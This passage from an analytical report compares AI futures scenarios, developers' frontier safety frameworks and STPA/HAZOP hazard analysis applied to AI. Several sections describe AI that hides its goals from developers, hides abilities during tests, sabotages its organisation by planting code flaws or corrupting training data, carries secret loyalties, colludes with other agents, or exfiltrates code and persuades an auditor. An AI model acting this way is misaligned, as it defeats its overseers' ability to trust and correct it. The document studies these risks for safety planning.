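Other governments act in the same scenarios. In Take-Off, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership, and China nationalises its AI industry. Britain loses influence and can't compete. Some of that weakness is probably realistic for a medium-sized country, but some comes from the rule that Britain can't respond. A minister who reads all five scenarios could easily conclude that Britain has fewer choices than it does.

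The Office doesn't follow the rule completely. In the 2026 scenario "Augmented Growth", allies including the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so it has presumably signed up, and officials can't use the scenario to test whether it should.

The British scenario sets leave out their own government, but few others do. Europe acts in the Centre's scenarios. In one ending, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers and joins the United States and China in banning the publication of large models. RAND's exercises focus on the American response.

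### How far ahead they look

Shell's planners typically looked 15 to 30 years ahead, and Kahn and Wiener looked 33. Most of the AI scenario sets stop at 2030. This is reasonable because AI changes so fast that details about 2045 would be close to fiction. The Centre for Future Generations had to revise its drafts while writing them, after Chinese companies released better open models than it had expected.

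Both of the Government Office for Science's sets of scenarios end in 2030, so the horizon shrank from about seven years in the first set to four in the second. In two of the 2026 scenarios, the AI that transforms the economy arrives only in 2029, which leaves about one year of life with it in each. A year is long enough to show layoffs, but not what happens to people who never got a first job or to a profession that has stopped training juniors. The Office adds a few paragraphs on each scenario's outlook to 2040, where it mentions the possible need for a new social contract.

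Some of the scenario sets do include slow changes. The Ottawa scenario "Precarious Precipice" includes gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer have much say. In "Slow Burn", many young people depend on AI companions and lose the motivation to make friends. The scenarios show these changes beginning but don't describe where they lead.

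### The same names in several places

The acknowledgements show that the teams were not very separate, so the similarity of their scenarios is weaker evidence that they have found the futures that matter than it would be from independent teams.

| Person | Main connection | Also contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Hamish Hobbs | Drafted the OECD scenarios | The British set of 2026 and the Centre's scenarios |
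| Dexter Docherty | Co-wrote the OECD scenarios | The Centre's scenarios |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs | Co-wrote the Ottawa report; used to run foresight at the OECD | The Centre's scenarios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland | Co-wrote AI 2027 | The Centre's scenarios |
| Anton Korinek | Wrote a set based on when AGI arrives | The British set of 2026 |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British set of 2026 | Interviews for the OECD scenarios |
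| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Studies AI risk at Cambridge | The British set of 2026 and the Centre's scenarios |

The groups that write scenarios also have institutional ties. Convergence Analysis founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members criticise each other's scenarios, and the Centre's staff attended regularly. RAND and the Centre jointly hold the copyright to RAND Europe's (2025) report on Europe's readiness for AGI. The Centre kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to stay independent of commercial interests, but this doesn't prevent it from sharing the habits of other scenario writers.

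The OECD set and the British set of 2026 even share some wording. In the fastest scenario of each, robots under AI control "handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments" across a wide range of jobs. In both sets, if progress continues at its recent pace, AI completes tasks that take a person a month and needs people mainly for high-level direction. The Government Office for Science discloses the connection, listing the OECD paper among its references and thanking Hobbs by name. Given the overlap, the two sets' descriptions of what AI can do in 2030 should count as roughly one opinion.

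The International AI Safety Report's writing team gave comments to Hobbs and colleagues, who also interviewed the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. According to the OECD, their paper contributed to the report's 2026 edition. The British set cites both. Readers who check the sources will find three official documents in agreement, and may not realise how much their authors had talked to each other.

Suppose six teams each have a 50% chance of missing some important future. If they work independently, the chance that all six miss it is one in 64. If they effectively form two independent groups, and the teams within each group have the same blind spots, the chance is one in four. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI scenarios. Agreement between HAZOP teams that share a method is hard to interpret for the same reason.

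Mutual review also has benefits, such as the second ending the Centre added to its arms-race scenario. People who know each other can still disagree. AI 2027 describes explosive progress, while the experts Hobbs interviewed mostly expected something between a slowdown and the recent pace. The sets probably don't include work by a team that has never met the others, such as labour economists in São Paulo who have not read AI 2027.

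### What the public worries about

Surveys are one way to check whether a small group of experts has overlooked something other people care about. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was much more likely to expect fewer jobs (64% to 39%) and more likely to be very worried that AI would weaken connections between people (57% to 37%).

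The experts in that survey don't write the scenarios, so the survey can't show that the scenarios are wrong, but it suggests where to look for gaps. Job losses are well covered. The British set of 2026 has a separate axis for them, added after reviewers asked, and the World Economic Forum's set is almost entirely about them. None of the sets has an axis for human connection. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its axes do not focus on social effects, and suggests that users work out the effects on loneliness, inequality and job quality themselves. Users who rely on the scores will miss these effects, because a scenario's scores stay the same even if people in it stop talking to each other.

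The Office did ask the public about its first set of five scenarios. A research company showed them to a group of people, who agreed that safety mattered more than capability and held government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs. They also found risks easier to picture than benefits, perhaps partly because the Office had deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. The exercise was small and quick, and it took place after the scenarios had been written, so participants could react to them but not propose others. For the second set, the Office relied on desk research, expert workshops and peer review.

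Public concern is a poor guide to some dangers. Hardly anyone outside the field would have thought of the central danger in Take-Off, an AI that hides its goals from its developers. Scenario writers can use surveys to learn what people value, but experts are usually better at identifying how a system could fail.

### Should a national set serve only its nation?

A government that pays for scenarios can fairly expect them to cover its own problems. A British official makes decisions about British hospitals but can do little about water in Chile. By this argument, scenarios that leave out most of the world are no worse than a HAZOP study that leaves out the factory next door.

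When the health department used the 2026 scenarios, its staff turned global cooperation into the question of whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and adoption into whether the health service gains skills or gets locked in to a supplier. Questions that specific would make little sense in scenarios for the whole world. The staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible and complete.

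A government with little time and deep uncertainty also has reason to concentrate on what it finds hardest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They make Roache's point about the stakes and keep Nordmann's "if", because they don't claim that superintelligence is coming. Their argument doesn't establish how much of its planning a government should devote to that possibility, and three of the five Ottawa scenarios are about superintelligence.

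The British guidance tries to account for futures that the scenarios leave out by having officials test their plans against three kinds of shock: policies that unexpectedly fail, trends that stop, and unforeseen events. One example is big technology companies falling behind at the frontier, which the scenarios otherwise assume won't happen. Like Kaplan and Garrick's row N+1, this reserves a place for whatever is missing. The prompts make it work better than a bare "other" category, but officials still have to think of the shocks.

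The defence becomes weaker when a set of scenarios is used outside the country it was written for. The Government Office for Science hopes that other governments, companies and civil society will find its scenarios useful, and the scenarios are free, carefully written and easy to adopt. An EU official who uses them also adopts the gaps that come from their British focus. Augmented Growth, for example, can't help the EU decide whether to agree to common safety standards, because the scenario assumes it already has.

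## What do AI developers' threat models cover, and what falls outside them?

AI developers choose which threat models to test for. Their lists are usually shorter than the lists of scenarios governments plan with, and they have more immediate effects because they determine which test results can delay a release. Companies publish these lists in frontier safety frameworks, which name the severe risks each company tracks and what it will do at set thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

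### From a threat model to a test

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* applies the same steps to four threat models. In one, a person or small group with limited resources uses an AI model to get a chemical or biological weapon.

The company works out what a model would have to do for this to happen, then tracks that capability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the capability is significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. A model that can do this has crossed the threshold, and the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

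Testers then look for the capability. In February they reported that Claude Opus 4.6, at the time Anthropic's most capable model, had a high level of knowledge in biology and chemistry. Anthropic uses programs that check the model's conversations as they happen, rewards people who find ways around the safeguards, and has controls against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, which is noticeably weaker in this field, has lighter protections. Finally, the company judges how much risk remains, which in this case it called "very low but not negligible".

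Developers can miss a risk at any of these steps. "Significantly" has no number attached, so two teams could draw different conclusions from the same test. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the 12 companies at 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. The choice of threat models matters most, because developers don't test for threats they haven't listed.

### What the frameworks list

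Chinese developers have published less than American ones. Stelling and colleagues note that Zhipu AI and Minimax had promised frameworks but not published them, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with tests in seven areas. The table compares it with four American frameworks, using the 2025 versions for OpenAI and Meta.

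| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Dropped in 2026 | Research only since 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 | No | Yes |
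| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes, separate since 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that deceives people or escapes control | Separate threshold since 2026 | Research only since 2025 | Added in 2025 | No | Yes |
| Collusion among AI systems | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Research only" means that OpenAI studies the risk but has set no threshold for it.

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation. In April OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and said it would address persuasion through rules on how people may use its products. In September Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had developed tests for this that include human participants. The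 two companies had access to much the same research, so the difference probably reflects their views of what a framework is for.

Google DeepMind has also changed its list in other ways. The 2024 original covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In February 2025, the company added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals. The 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* has a heading for misalignment but no longer has one for autonomy, so readers have to work out how much of the old autonomy domain the misalignment heading covers.

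Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but no longer for radiological and nuclear weapons. It also sets a separate threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### How reviewers score the lists

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk identification, they asked whether a company covers the known risks and explains what it leaves out, has a way to find new risks, and works out how each risk would lead to harm.

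OpenAI had the highest score for risk identification, 32%, followed by Anthropic (26%), Meta (23%) and Google DeepMind (22%). The median was 16%. Even a framework that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would have scored only 47%.

The companies did worst at finding unknown risks. None scored above 10% for a process to discover new kinds of risk before release. Meta did better on monitoring after release, because it holds workshops to look for new threats and allows for adding new areas of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left risks out. Cohere, which scored near the bottom overall, did explain that it excludes self-copying AI because it considers the research immature and the threat models unclear.

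These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unexpected problems in 2022, but reviewers could not credit it for work that wasn't in its framework. The reviewers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. The 2026 version would probably score higher because it requires the company to publish its criteria for choosing threat models.

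A framework gets credit in the scoring for covering four suggested areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. A company can therefore score well on coverage by matching other people's lists, even if those lists share gaps.

### Arguing that a list is long enough

Anthropic has tried to show that its list of pathways is sufficient for one threat model, in which an AI sabotages the organisation using it. Its February report describes eight ways an AI could do this, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. A further section covers "other pathways", much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

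Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes this claim explicit: "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company counts harm through unlisted pathways separately and argues that it is low. The argument seems to rest largely on staff having tried to think of more pathways and found only those listed. It deserves some weight because the staff know the systems well, but even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to the causes missing from a car fault tree.

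Anthropic mainly asks outside reviewers about the threats it has already named. Under its policy, they judge whether a report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks" and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree. They may point out a missing threat, but the policy includes no specific instruction to look for one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research.

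In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic can revise an estimate this way only for threats it already rates.

### The same model in two settings

Suppose a hospital runs one copy of an AI model in a chat window on its website and gives another copy access to staff email and the appointment system. A test of the model's skills gives the same result for both copies, but only the second can cancel 400 appointments overnight.

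*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that many developers concentrate on what a model can do and on its tendencies, such as hiding its abilities during tests. They give less systematic attention to affordances, meaning what a model's tools, permissions and surroundings allow it to do. Configuration also matters, as in the lapse described in Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which had nothing to do with the models' capabilities.

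Risks are even easier to miss when several companies combine their products. A bank may buy an agent from a software firm, which runs it on another company's model and connects it to a third company's payment service. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard method for listing these dependencies or deciding who is responsible for each connection. The model's developer can test the model thoroughly, and the payment company can test its service, without anyone testing what the agent does when a payment fails halfway.

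Developers have a practical reason to concentrate on capabilities, since they can measure these before release, while customers choose most permissions afterwards. This reason doesn't apply to a developer's own agents, because the developer chooses the tools and default settings and could test the most common combinations.

### What European law adds

The EU's Code of Practice asks for more. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it has them consider affordances, configuration and context as well as capabilities. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

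- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also consider what other risks their models could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then decide which of these are systemic. Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact in the EU, and can spread at scale. This definition excludes many harms. For example, if people become dependent on a companion app that works just as well with a small, old model, a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced AI.

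Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for these duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy does not list everything the company assesses.

California's law may encourage shorter lists of risks. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company adds a risk that the law doesn't require and makes a firm promise about it, the state can enforce that promise too. The company can avoid this by leaving the risk out or by writing that it "may consider" taking action.

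### A much longer list

In 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published the AI Risk Repository, an attempt to collect all the risks of AI. It began with 777 descriptions of risks from 43 documents and now has more than 1,700. The team sorted the risks into seven domains and counted how many of the original documents mentioned each domain.

| Domain | Documents that mention it | Coverage in the five frameworks |
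|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 76% | Dangerous abilities and goals, but not everyday unreliability |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 73% | Little, apart from shifts of power caused by automated research |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 71% | None |
| Privacy and security | 68% | Mainly theft of the models themselves |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 68% | The main subject |
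| Misinformation | 44% | None, except as part of deliberate manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 41% | None |

The frameworks concentrate on two of the seven domains. Their priorities could still be right, because the percentages measure how often authors mention a risk, not how much harm it could do. Discrimination appears in far more documents than a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, but such a pandemic could kill millions of people.

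The repository also shows that a single expert list is usually incomplete. Slattery and colleagues divided the seven domains into 23 subdomains. The average document mentioned about a third of these, and the broadest mentioned about 70%. The repository itself had no category for risks from interactions between AI systems until an update in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that such lists can seem complete when they are not.

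### Harms that build up

Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to a baseline such as the models already available. If each release may be slightly riskier than the last, the total can rise a long way without any release failing. Starting from a risk R₀, with each release adding a share *m*, the risk after *n* releases is

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + m)ⁿ

If each release adds 10% to the risk, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses it. The company promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and any risk report that relies heavily on the marginal argument needs the board's approval.

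Harms can also add to each other. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe caused by AI from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't withstand a shock. For example, voice-cloning fraud might lead people to ignore official phone calls, including a real warning about contaminated water a year later. A company that rates fraud and attacks on water systems separately will miss the connection.

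Anthropic does consider some interactions among the threats it lists. It worries that automated AI research could make all the other threats arrive sooner. In February, it called this possible acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its conclusion that the risks are low.

### Loss of influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow process. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of that work, governments and companies have less reason to consider what people want. Each step can be legal and even popular. For example, a city might let AI assess benefit claims because it is faster, then let it draft the rules because it has handled the claims. After ten years, there might be no official who understands the system well enough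 to change it.

Humans could gradually lose influence without any AI deceiving anyone, so tests for misalignment would not detect it. This risk also fits poorly with OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, which require it to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A gradual loss of influence might be severe and irreversible, but there is no agreed way to measure it in a model before release.

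### Insiders who seize power

Most misuse threat models are about outsiders, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers misuse by the leaders of AI companies and governments. In the past, people who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems could replace many of them. Someone with enough access might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and every organisation that uses the model could then be relying on a system with that loyalty.

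Anthropic addresses part of this danger under automated research, which it says could upset the balance of power within and between countries. Its policy recommends that companies with such AI restrict what their own staff can do with it, "up to and including the company’s CEO". But Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow it alone. For its own part, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to check the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

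According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025 from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. The August 2026 report does claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and this claim bears on secret loyalties, but the argument for it takes up about a page at most.

### Many agents at once

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Suppose 30 shipping companies use agents that each respond sensibly to a storm by booking space at the nearest open port. Together they block the port, even though each agent would pass if tested alone.

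Ziosi and colleagues find that most assessments still examine models in isolation, and that methods for testing groups of agents remain underdeveloped. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was an exception in 2025, when it tested for collusion, but the 2026 edition of its tests concentrated on five areas that did not include collusion.

### Emotional dependence

A chatbot that is always available and agreeable may lead some people to withdraw from others, which gives them more reason to go back to it. In a four-week experiment in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Those who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

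None of the five frameworks has a threshold for this, but developers do work on it. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, which it runs separately from its framework. Anthropic has a team that studies self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions.

### What kind of omission is each?

| Threat | How the frameworks treat it | Kind of omission |
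|---|---|---|
| Accumulating and interacting harms | Companies mostly rate risks one at a time | Outside the scope, for lack of a method |
| Gradual loss of influence | No threshold, and no test of a single model would show it | Outside the scope |
| Power seized by insiders | Anthropic includes part of it under automated research | Absorbed into a broader label |
| Interactions among agents | Developers mostly test models one at a time | Outside the scope, for lack of a method |
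| Emotional dependence | Other teams handle it | Considered and left to others |

Some of these threats could fit in two rows. For example, a company may have considered gradual disempowerment and discarded it, but outsiders can't tell unless it publishes the decision. All five threats already have their own literature, so asking more experts for ideas would do little to address them. Addressing them requires methods for measuring them and someone whose job is to use those methods.

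### The case for a short list

Anthropic argues in its February report that it can develop stronger safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by spreading its staff across many. It prioritizes threats that are both highly damaging and highly likely, that AI clearly makes worse, and that seem realistic given history. It also considers whether a threat would give early warning, because prevention matters more when there is no time to react.

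These criteria work well for biological weapons. A single release could cause a disaster that nobody could undo, and the developer controls both the model and many of the safeguards. The criteria also give a reasonable basis for leaving emotional dependence out of the framework. It develops over weeks or months, and a company can look for it in conversations and change the model's behaviour when it finds a problem, although some people will already have been harmed by then.

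Relying on history is riskier. Safety analysts at fuel depots also relied on what past accidents usually looked like, and did not plan for the explosion at Buncefield. Anthropic makes an exception when it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the historical pattern, but this exception helps only if someone notices those reasons in time.

Developers' other teams also address some risks that their scaling policies leave out. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including cyber operations, surveillance, influence operations and fraud. Only one of the seven, biological misuse, has a threshold in the company's scaling policy. Anthropic therefore works on cyberattacks even though its policy has no threshold for them. But the threat intelligence team investigates people who have already tried to misuse a model, while a threshold can require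 stronger safeguards before release.

Existing laws cover some of the harms that developers' threat models leave out. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans unfairly is subject to discrimination law in many countries, and a regulator can examine its decisions, which the model's developer may never see.

### The risks that nobody owns

The argument that someone else will deal with a risk fails when no one else has the information or authority to do so. In the shipping example, each company can see only its own agent, and each developer only how its own model behaves. Port operators find out about the problem when the ships arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI could each test thousands of copies of their own models together, but they would have to cooperate to test their models with each other's.

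Accumulating risk poses a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues assign the problem to developers, researchers and evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations, which suggests that no single body can solve it. A regulator could set a fixed baseline and measure every model against it, but would need results from all the main developers.

A company is also badly placed to guard against its own leaders. It can restrict their access and record what they do, but someone has to be able to act on the records without the leaders' permission. Anthropic's board and a separate trust receive its risk reports, and the board gets quarterly updates on possible breaches of company policy reported by staff. These arrangements would help most against a plot involving only a few people, and less if a government wanted the company's leaders to succeed.

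No one is obviously responsible for dealing with people's gradual loss of influence. Anthropic's economists track how quickly workplaces adopt AI, and governments publish employment figures. Either source might show that people are losing their place in the economy, but no threshold in Anthropic's framework depends on whether this is happening.

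## What happens when engineers' hazard methods are applied to AI?

The 30 shipping agents blocked a port although each did what its developer intended. Chemical plants also have accidents in which every part works as intended, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that HAZOP and fault trees are poor at predicting them. Researchers have tried her alternative method on AI. It helps people find causes they might otherwise overlook, but mostly for harms that someone has already listed.

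### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on an assumption from that time. They assume that an accident starts when a part fails or a condition such as pressure departs from normal, and that one failure leads to the next until somebody gets hurt. This works well for a cracked pipe, but software doesn't break that way. It usually does exactly what its developers intended, and causes harm in a situation they had not thought about.

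Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant and warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. It did react, and gas built up. Liquid also rose too high in a connected vessel, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded, even though the safety devices had worked as designed until then.

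A HAZOP might have caught part of this, because applying the guide word "no" to the gas flow in that line directly suggests a blocked outlet. But a team that thought the reaction impossible would probably have seen little danger in a blockage. The catalyst's composition had changed since the original tests, and the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, so somebody in the company could have supplied the missing fact.

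### How STPA works

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths or stolen money, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. It draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
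3. It goes through the instructions and looks for unsafe control actions. An instruction can cause harm if it never comes, if it comes when it is unsafe, if the timing or order is wrong, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. It works out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen.

In the last step, the team examines the assumptions each controller, human or machine, acts on. The operators at Moerdijk thought the alarms were normal for a start-up, and they added heat because the reactor seemed to be warming too slowly. An STPA team would ask why they thought so, where many accident reports would just call it human error. The team would find that nobody had trained the operators for start-ups and that their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

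Leveson considers a study at a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. An experienced HAZOP team had studied part of the plant before it opened and produced 436 actions, but missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later analysed the same design and identified the fire's causes, with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

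The result is impressive, but the fertiliser plant had already had an accident that its HAZOP missed, so STPA could not have done worse on that accident. Leveson, who created STPA, lists 11 kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider and none that STPA missed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), by other researchers, reports that people often think STPA finds all the causes that older reliability-based methods find, and more. A comparison at one plant can't establish that. When MacGregor compared HAZOP with another rival method, each found causes that the other had missed.

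### An illustration: the agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from an inbox, compares each with the firm's order and tells the bank to pay. A bookkeeper approves anything above $10,000. The table applies three HAZOP guide words and STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the step where the agent tells the bank to pay. The design intent is to pay the right supplier the right amount, once, by the due date. All the entries are invented.

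| Prompt | What goes wrong | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP: "no" | The supplier gets no money | The invoice landed in the spam folder |
| HAZOP: "more" | The agent pays $9,400 instead of $940 | It misread the decimal point |
| HAZOP: "other than" | The money goes to a fraudster | A forged email gave new bank details |
| STPA: not provided | The supplier gets no money | The approval request went only to the bookkeeper, who is on holiday |
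| STPA: provided when unsafe | The firm pays for tiles it has sent back | The site manager records returns in a system the agent can't read |
| STPA: wrong time or order | The firm pays twice | The bank confirms payments overnight, but the agent tries again after an hour |
| STPA: wrong duration | Monthly crane hire continues after the crane has gone | The end date is in a paper contract |

Both methods find the missing payment, but with different causes. The HAZOP entries mostly begin with a mistake or a trick. In the tiles case, nobody makes a mistake. The site manager records the return, the agent matches the invoice to the order, and the bank pays. An STPA team would probably notice the problem because its diagram has no arrow from the site manager to the agent.

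A HAZOP team could also find the tiles under "other than" and the double payment by applying "more" to the number of payments. The forged email would fit STPA's second type. The example therefore shows where each method directs attention, but not which method finds more problems.

Both methods can also miss a harm because of how the firm sets up the analysis. Suppose the firm wants to hold on to its cash, and the agent pays small suppliers late because they rarely charge interest. A plumber with three employees goes bankrupt as a result. If the firm listed only its own losses in the first step, an STPA team would note the late payment but analyze it no further, because it costs the firm nothing.

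### What analysts found when they tried this on AI

OpenAI was early to use hazard analysis on a language model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company assessed Codex, a model that wrote computer code. Engineers usually know much about how a system can fail before they analyse it. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team first tested what it could do. For example, Codex could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more.

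The team then looked for ways Codex could cause harm when customers used it, and judged these against a list of harms it had drawn up for the purpose. It called these harms novel, so its list went beyond earlier ones. But the stages it sets out, from testing to mitigation, don't include comparing its list with anyone else's. The analysis also dates quickly, because later models no longer had many of the weaknesses the team had measured.

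In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues tested whether methods built for physical accidents could identify social and ethical risks. They applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part of a system could fail, to the process of developing an image generator. Measuring how much these methods miss would require a different study design.

A follow-up, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), adapted STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI. It concluded that the method can detect sources of harm in both the development and the operation of AI systems. Those stages cover more of a system's life than a test of a finished model does, but the finding doesn't show how many hazards existing threat models miss.

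*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) came closer to such a comparison. Mylius analyzed a situation in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent might send secret code out of the company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

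Mylius drew the control structure and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In one loss scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nobody checks that it worked. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is fine. He found several causes that the sketch did not state explicitly, including organisational ones, such as a security team that lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown.

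The test was easy because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius did not compare his results with an independent list, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also took his 18 hazards from threat modelling that he assumed somebody had already done, so his analysis explains how a known danger could come about. All six losses in his table are losses to the AI company, although he notes that a full analysis could add others, such as harm to national security.

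*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to carry out STPA. It finds hazards such as a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis. Analysts had overlooked these hazards because they had always applied the method to systems such as aircraft and infusion pumps, never to their own tools. Of the four kinds of omission, this is one of scope.

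### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis is tedious. Mylius's analysis has at least 24 control actions, and asking four questions about each means answering nearly 100 questions before anyone looks for a cause. Engineers have therefore tried giving the work to language models. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst discuss three versions of a simple system with ChatGPT and concluded that such models may be useful as assistants.

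Some later results look very good. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for a braking system. Human reviewers judged 78% of the unsafe actions and 98% of the loss scenarios correct and useful. But the example came from the STPA handbook, which is free to download, so the model may have seen the answers in training. The percentages also don't account for unsafe actions the model left out.

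Language models have done worse on HAZOP worksheets. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, a drawing of a plant and compared their worksheets with one by experts. The similarity scores were all above 86%, yet only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so even at the highest validity rate, only about 13 would be valid.

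*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry. The models were good at naming who could get hurt. They were bad at describing how the accident would happen, with a best score of 0.2 out of 1, because they left out details such as the slope of the road. It may be unfair to mark the models down for some of these omissions. In the paper's printed example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road, but the description of the scenario does not.

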